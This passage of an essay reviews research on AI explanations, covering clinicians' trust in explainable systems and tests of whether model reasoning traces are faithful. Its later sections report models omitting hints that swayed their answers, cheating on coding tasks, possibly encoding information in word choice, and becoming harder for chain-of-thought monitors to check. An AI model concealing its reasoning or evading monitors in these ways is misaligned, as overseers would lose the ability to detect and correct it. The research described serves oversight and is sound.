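Researchers can't give doctors a deliberately faulty system to use on real patients, so the most direct tests of bad advice use simulated cases. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline for their accuracy, and six with predictions from an AI model. In three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a deliberately biased one.

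Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of images showing what had influenced the model. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. On their own, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

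According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features that the biased model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction. In the experiment with cats and dogs, students expected more mistakes from a system when its boxes covered patches of background. But a coloured area on a chest X-ray is much easier to misread than a patch of grass behind a dog, and a clinician who suspected pneumonia may have taken it as a sign that the model had found pneumonia too.

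The explanations were faithful enough to expose the fault, and the participants were qualified to recognise it, but the fault still harmed their decisions. This result covers only one kind of picture, though, and a sentence stating that the model had relied on bone density might have worked better.

Explanations written in sentences have their own problems, as an exercise with electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) showed. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists to diagnose 20 ECGs online. This exercise was also a simulation, with a simulated AI that gave the right diagnosis in 70% of cases. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, but participants believed that the AI had generated them. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. All eight were for cases of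 medium or high difficulty, where a reader would most need help.

Participants rated their trust in AI systems for reading ECGs before and after the exercise. Trust rose significantly among the less experienced readers but not among the experts. By the second rating, everyone had seen both the AI's diagnoses and its explanations, so the rise can't be attributed to the explanations alone. The AI was also more accurate than the average participant, and Cabitza and colleagues had arranged for its first five diagnoses to be right. They acknowledge that they can't separate these influences, but suspect that the explanations mattered most.

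Participants who rated the explanations highly ended the exercise with much more trust in AI (a rank correlation of 0.71), while the link with their initial trust was weak (0.27). They also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output. The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, though the second figure could be due to chance. With only 44 participants, the two correlations are too close to show that highly rated explanations mainly led to correct changes.

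Correct explanations got slightly higher ratings than wrong ones, but the difference could be due to chance, so the exercise offers no good evidence that even cardiologists could tell them apart. The researchers didn't measure whether explanations raised the readers' confidence in their diagnoses. They mention preliminary results from another experiment, in which visual explanations made people slightly less confident in their final decision.

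### What people say they want

Outside such exercises, much of the evidence is what people say about explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians who treat HIV discussed an AI system that flags high-risk patients. They wanted to know why it had flagged someone before deciding whether to act, though not for every patient. Most often, they asked for an explanation only when the prediction differed from their own judgment.

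*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a similar attitude in a survey of acute care workers, such as emergency physicians and nurses. Of those surveyed, 79% agreed that people trust AI more when they understand how it produces its results, while 47% agreed that the insights it gives are reliable and accurate. The margins of error, 67% to 88% for the first figure and 35% to 60% for the second, imply only about 60 respondents.

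The study interprets the 32-point gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency rather than on an assumption that AI is reliable. The two answers don't establish this, because they show only that at least 32% of respondents think understanding increases trust and do not agree that AI is reliable. The survey doesn't show whether an explanation from an AI system would make those people trust it more or give them further reasons to doubt it.

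The survey statement about understanding expresses a wish, or at most a prediction. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who get one with similar people who don't. The measured effect can differ from what respondents say because they probably imagine a clear, correct explanation that they have time to read, while the real one may be a blurred patch of colour on an X-ray. The statement also assumes that people will understand the system, but a designer can only supply an explanation and hope that they do.

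People may not read the explanations they say they want. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews two studies by Naiseh and colleagues of physicians and pharmacists making decisions about cancer treatment. These clinicians generally liked the idea of explanations but often skipped them because they seemed repetitive, complicated or irrelevant, or slowed the decision down. Others looked through them only to confirm what they already thought. In the later study, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations.

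Recruiting News Network reports on an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to, especially when their own bonus depended on whether the borrower repaid the loan. Higher stakes evidently don't always make people examine the reasons for an AI's rating more carefully, and may lead them to avoid learning something that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

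A stated wish for explanations is still useful evidence about what people will accept. If doctors refuse to use an unexplained system, their hospital has a practical problem, even if explanations would not improve any diagnosis. Doctors may also need reasons to give to their patients. A person can also want explanations without wanting to trust the system more. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that models people can understand may also create distrust, because they let users decide whether trust is appropriate.

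In the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, adding reasons raised trust scores by an average of 17.52%. But clinicians' average trust score was 57% higher when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.8). Comparing the effect of reasons with that of agreement is not quite fair, because agreement was not randomly assigned. Still, the results suggest that clinicians judged the system mainly by whether its answer matched their own, even when it gave its reasons.

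### Pooling the results

Atf and Lewis pooled the results of 90 studies on explainability and trust published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218.

A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose in exact proportion to explainability, and 0 would mean no such tendency. At 0.196, either one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.196² = 0.038). If both follow bell curves, people who score above the median on explainability have a 56% chance of also scoring above the median on trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Atf and Lewis call this link "moderate" in the abstract, but on the scale they give in the text, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

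They also report an *I²* of about 78%. This is the estimated share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between the studies, for example in the systems, the people or the questionnaires. The other 22% or so is chance variation, which would occur even if all the studies had measured the same underlying correlation, because each had a limited number of participants.

The narrow interval from 0.174 to 0.218 therefore describes only the average. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. People who find a system explainable trust it noticeably more in some settings and hardly more in others.

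The paper later gives a different figure for the correlation, 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210 and a test statistic that would imply a much wider interval. The first set of figures is internally consistent, and the conclusion would be the same with either set. More puzzlingly, Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report suitable statistics, yet they write that 30 of the 90 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how those studies yielded a correlation. The analysis also concentrates on systems other than generative AI, so it doesn't show how people respond to explanations from language models.

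Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation can't establish this. In a survey, the same person may rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system for its accuracy, or because a colleague recommended it, may rate both highly. Trust could also come first, if people are more easily satisfied by explanations from a system they already trust. To measure how explanations affect trust, researchers would have to give them to some people and not others, then pool only those comparisons.

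Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found ten studies of how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. They counted the findings instead of averaging them. Five studies reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

The count of five to three makes the evidence look more favourable than it is. One of the five positive studies, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that they were more inclined to trust an algorithm if they *perceived* its results as explainable, which is again a correlation. In another, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this change was self-reported. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

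One of the studies that found no effect was also weak, with only two physicians, but another was the second largest of the ten. In it, Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays with AI advice to 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Marks on the image explaining the advice had no significant effect on either group's confidence in their final diagnosis. The non-radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks, while the radiologists showed no clear benefit. Explanations can evidently help people make better decisions without making them more confident, but a count of findings about trust would record this study only as "no effect".

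### Why the pooled answers differ

Other meta-analyses measure how well people decide with AI rather than how much they trust it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, but found no difference in performance between people given explanations and those given only the AI's answers.

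*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this result.

One set of numbers could produce all of these findings, even though they look contradictory. Suppose clinicians diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly on their own, 78 with an AI system's answers, and still 78 when they also get explanations, while the system alone would get 85 right. With the answers and explanations, the clinicians get eight more cases right than they do on their own, the same number as with the answers only, and seven fewer than the system alone. If those who find the explanations clear also tend to trust the system more, a survey of the same clinicians will also find a positive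 correlation.

Schemmer and colleagues found no effect in the second comparison, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to add explanations to a system that already gives answers. But an average effect of zero can include some explanations that help and others that do harm. The results for mazes and film reviews would cancel out in such an average, as would those for a task where the explanation exposes the system's mistakes and one where it hides them.

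Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) therefore separate explanations by type in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. They report more trust in 24 of 33 assessments and better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34. These counts have the same weaknesses as those of Rosenbacke and colleagues, and Ud Din and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

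In several of the studies, explanations that showed similar cases or referred to medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Heat maps and other methods that mark the influential parts of an image were more often associated with better opinions, but their relationship with decisions was less clear. This fits the mushroom experiments, in which pictures of similar mushrooms helped people more than heat maps did.

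## Tests of whether an AI's explanation reflects its own computation

The clinicians in these studies could compare an explanation with a patient's scan, but not with the computation behind the AI's answer. Researchers can partly make that comparison by changing a model's input or the numbers inside it and checking whether the explanation changes to match.

These tests show whether a reader can infer an AI system's internal state from its explanations. That inference requires a reliable link between the state and the words. The factory monitoring system lacked one, since it usually blamed the voltage dip whatever its internal state was.

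Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that nobody can directly observe the true explanation of a model's answer. Researchers therefore set up situations where they know at least part of that explanation or can check something that follows from it.

### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they preceded a multiple-choice question with examples whose correct answer was always the first option. Models followed the pattern, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The models' reasoning traces did not mention such influences, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

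In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models, using six types of hint with exam questions from many subjects. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length doesn't show that it is complete. Young also reports that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

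These rates affect how much a reader can infer when a trace doesn't mention a hint. Suppose 30% of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model never mentions a hint it didn't use. If it discloses 25% of the hints it uses, a trace that mentions no hint lowers the probability that the answer depended on one from 30% to only about 24%. If it discloses 90%, the probability falls to about 4%.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Five types presented the wrong answer as a Stanford professor's answer, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, part of the question's data, the answer the automatic grader expected, or the contents of a stolen answer key. The sixth moved the wrong option to first place.

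Across the five hints that added text, models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. By this measure, the traces disclosed 69.7% of the hints that changed the models' answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

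In a second method, Young counted a hint as disclosed if the trace contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two methods.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
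| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint may arise because a trace can mention the professor's opinion, work through the question, and reach the same answer by an apparently independent argument. A keyword search would count this as disclosure, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not. A reader would know that the model had seen the professor's opinion, but would still get the wrong idea of why it chose its answer.

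DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 74.8% by Young's main measure and 94.8% by his second. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure may explain why his figure is higher than Chen's. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints used and how traces are judged, as well as on the model.

Some of the missing disclosures may not have been failures, because a model can switch to the suggested option by chance. When that option was moved to first place, switches occurred in only about 3% of runs, and much of that could be chance. With the hint about an earlier conversation, they occurred in about 11%. If chance accounted for 3 of those 11 percentage points, there was no influence from the hint to disclose in those cases, and the disclosure rate among the remaining switches would be about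 50% instead of 35.5%.

In addition, some users see the final answer but not the trace, so they usually won't find out about the hint. Young searched for keywords separately in the traces and the final answers, and found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also arise because he had asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons.

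Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting reasoning into models' traces changed their answers, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning when asked about those answers. They disclosed extreme reasoning, which a user would most want to know about, less often than plausible reasoning. Even Qwen3-235B, which often disclosed plausible reasoning, disclosed extreme reasoning only 17.9% of the time. The post-hoc explanations were therefore less faithful than the traces, at least about this one influence.

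Hint tests have become harder to use on the newest models. Mayne and colleagues note that the tests work only if a hint can mislead the model, which happens less often as models improve. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". When a model ignores the hint, researchers have nothing to look for in its reasoning trace, but the trace may still leave out whatever did determine the answer.

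### Predicting answers to altered questions

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model diagnoses heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive, a reader would expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient. If the model gives the same diagnosis, the explanation was misleading. Researchers call predicting the model's answer in a similar case *counterfactual simulation*, to distinguish it from predicting the answer to the original question (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026).

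Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon resign, and explained each answer. The researchers then picked a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

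The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. If *A* is the accuracy of the predictions without explanations and *B* the accuracy with them, the score is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they gain 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the score is 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled.

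Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for scores of 11% to 36.5%. The best models' explanations thus corrected about a third of the mistaken predictions. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. No model's explanations could have scored 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that the highest possible score for Qwen3-32B was 77.8%, and its actual score was 35.6%.

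This is the best evidence so far that models' explanations contain information about how they decide. But a reasonable explanation of how age affects the risk of heart disease might help predict a model's answers even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the three strongest models in each family.

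| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in all five families, by more than chance would produce. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, an explanation from an outside model with no access to the computation gave readers between 88% and 95% of the same benefit.

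A model could have this small remaining advantage without inspecting its own computation. A model that gives age a lot of weight when it diagnoses patients may also do so when it writes about diagnosis, because both depend on the same training. Its explanation would then match its behaviour better than an outsider's explanation would, just as a doctor's general views on heart disease help predict her diagnoses even if she can't say what she was thinking about a particular patient. Such an explanation may be good enough for learning the system's habits, but it is less useful for finding out what happened in one unusual case.

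In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The wider results mostly do not support the idea that models hide biases their developers have trained them not to express, though that example might suggest it. When the models judged people's incomes, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, and most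 useful for diabetes, at 42.8%.

The predictors in these tests were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. But predicting what a system will do is different from knowing when it is wrong, as the income experiment with charts showed.

Results were worse for open-ended requests than for judgments about tables of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to such requests. Users have most reason to ask for an explanation when a system behaves strangely, but explanations from the two models tested did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small model to the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped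 weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Reporting a state that researchers have planted

A model could give a useful explanation by drawing on general knowledge, so tests that use hints or predictions don't show whether it has any access to its own internal state. To test this, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the model reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic conducted and first reported in 2025.

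While processing text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it responded to a request to talk about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

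The model's response had to be coherent, state that it detected something, and name the concept correctly. The model also had to report the detection before writing the word for the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the answer from its own output, as a person might realise she is angry from hearing herself shout.

Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and location in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

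A positive report like this would be much more informative than a negative one. Suppose the chance of an injection is 50%. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" should raise the probability of an injection to at least 87%. A "no" should lower it only to about 44%, because the model misses most injections. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

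Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injected thought and named the concept. Models also described the thoughts as intrusions or sudden feelings, and he suspects that the models may have made up many of these other details. The verified and unverified parts appeared in the same fluent paragraph, and a reader could not have told them apart from the text alone.

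In another experiment, which is closer to a request for an explanation, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually replied that it had been an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional. Its account of its intention thus depended on its internal state as well as the visible text, which is the kind of link that backward inference needs.

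### How far the introspection results go

Other researchers have found the same ability in open-weight models, but their results suggest that it is narrower than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on where in the network it was made, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was tested in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

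When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes would probably be related to that concept, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people also invent explanations for what is going on in their minds.

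Their controls show that an injection evidently also makes a model more likely to agree to odd suggestions. With some settings, injections made Qwen just as likely to report that *another* model had received an injected thought. Even with settings that avoided this problem, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than that, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a general bias towards "yes" in a much smaller model, and notes that larger models may not share it.

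The ability seems to come from a particular stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that Gemma3-27B, before it was trained as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. After that training, it detected 10.8% of moderate-strength injections, with no false positives. When the researchers disabled the part of its internal processing associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false positives to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having internal states, and these denials hid some of what it could detect.

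The researchers also traced the process inside the network and found that some components responded to many kinds of disturbance and switched off others that normally led to the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depended on mostly separate components in later layers. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting an injection and identifying it.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the internal state while keeping the visible text the same, and interprets the results as a functional form of metacognition, in which a model processes information about its own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the objection that models may only be detecting an anomaly, since they can't reliably tell interference with their internal state from a manipulated input. For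 someone reading an explanation, the label matters less than how much the report conveys, because a model that can report only that something is odd can't explain why it recommended a treatment.

Models may also fail to report a state that clearly affects them. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected patterns associated with pain. The patterns changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still detect them where the models formed their answers. After training, a model could name the patterns without error. Without that training, models reported them no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

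### Incomplete traces that are still informative

According to Young, Baker and colleagues argued that a trace can help people detect bad behaviour even if it does not fully match the model's computation. Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks and its trace mentions the plan to cheat 60% of the time. Someone who reads the trace will catch many more cases than someone who sees only the finished program.

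*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes measuring what researchers call monitorability by comparing a monitor that sees only the model's actions with one that also reads its reasoning trace. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the trace is complete. But it tests less than a patient or clinician would want to know, because a trace that reveals cheating may still give the wrong reasons for a diagnosis.

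The case that a model's written trace reflects its computation is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing down the steps. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. If the model depends on what it has written, the trace has to contain at least some of the real computation. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade monitors in such cases.

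A model can copy an answer attributed to a professor without writing any steps, so the hint in these tests can affect the answer without passing through the trace. Low rates of disclosing hints are therefore little evidence about whether traces of long calculations reflect the model's computation. Good results on calculations likewise tell us little about traces for simple judgments, such as which of two job applicants to recommend, because a bias could affect those judgments without any written steps.

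Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. If researchers change 340 to 350 and the final answer changes from 408 to 418, the model was using the written number. If the answer stays at 408, the model either found it in another way or corrected the error. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Claude models in 2023 and, according to Young, found that the influence of the written steps on the answer varied widely between tasks.

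A model may need its trace even if the trace's words are inaccurate. Davies and Bearman point out that writing more text gives a model extra computation, which may help it even if the text does not describe that computation. The model might also encode information in its choice of words. Researchers can test for this by rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording contained information that a reader would not see. No single test covers all of these possibilities, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of tests.

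Recent models also seem to depend less on written steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor. Other developers have since made similar statements, which Davies and Bearman collect. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, although it considered the traces legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, though its internal audits suggested that unfaithful reasoning was becoming less common. Each company tested its own models, and the tests differed, so these statements can't show whose traces are the most reliable.

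The Russian business publication Инк reports on another OpenAI study of several generations of its models, which found that newer ones can increasingly solve difficult problems without writing detailed steps. According to the study, this is due to the models' greater ability, their design and training, and efforts to save computing power. The study also includes a caution that a model's control over what it writes in a trace doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. In some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

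Earlier OpenAI research, which the same article describes, found that a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace could sometimes match a more powerful model that wrote much less. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company that handles millions of requests may therefore save money by using the more powerful model, even though its reasoning is harder to check.
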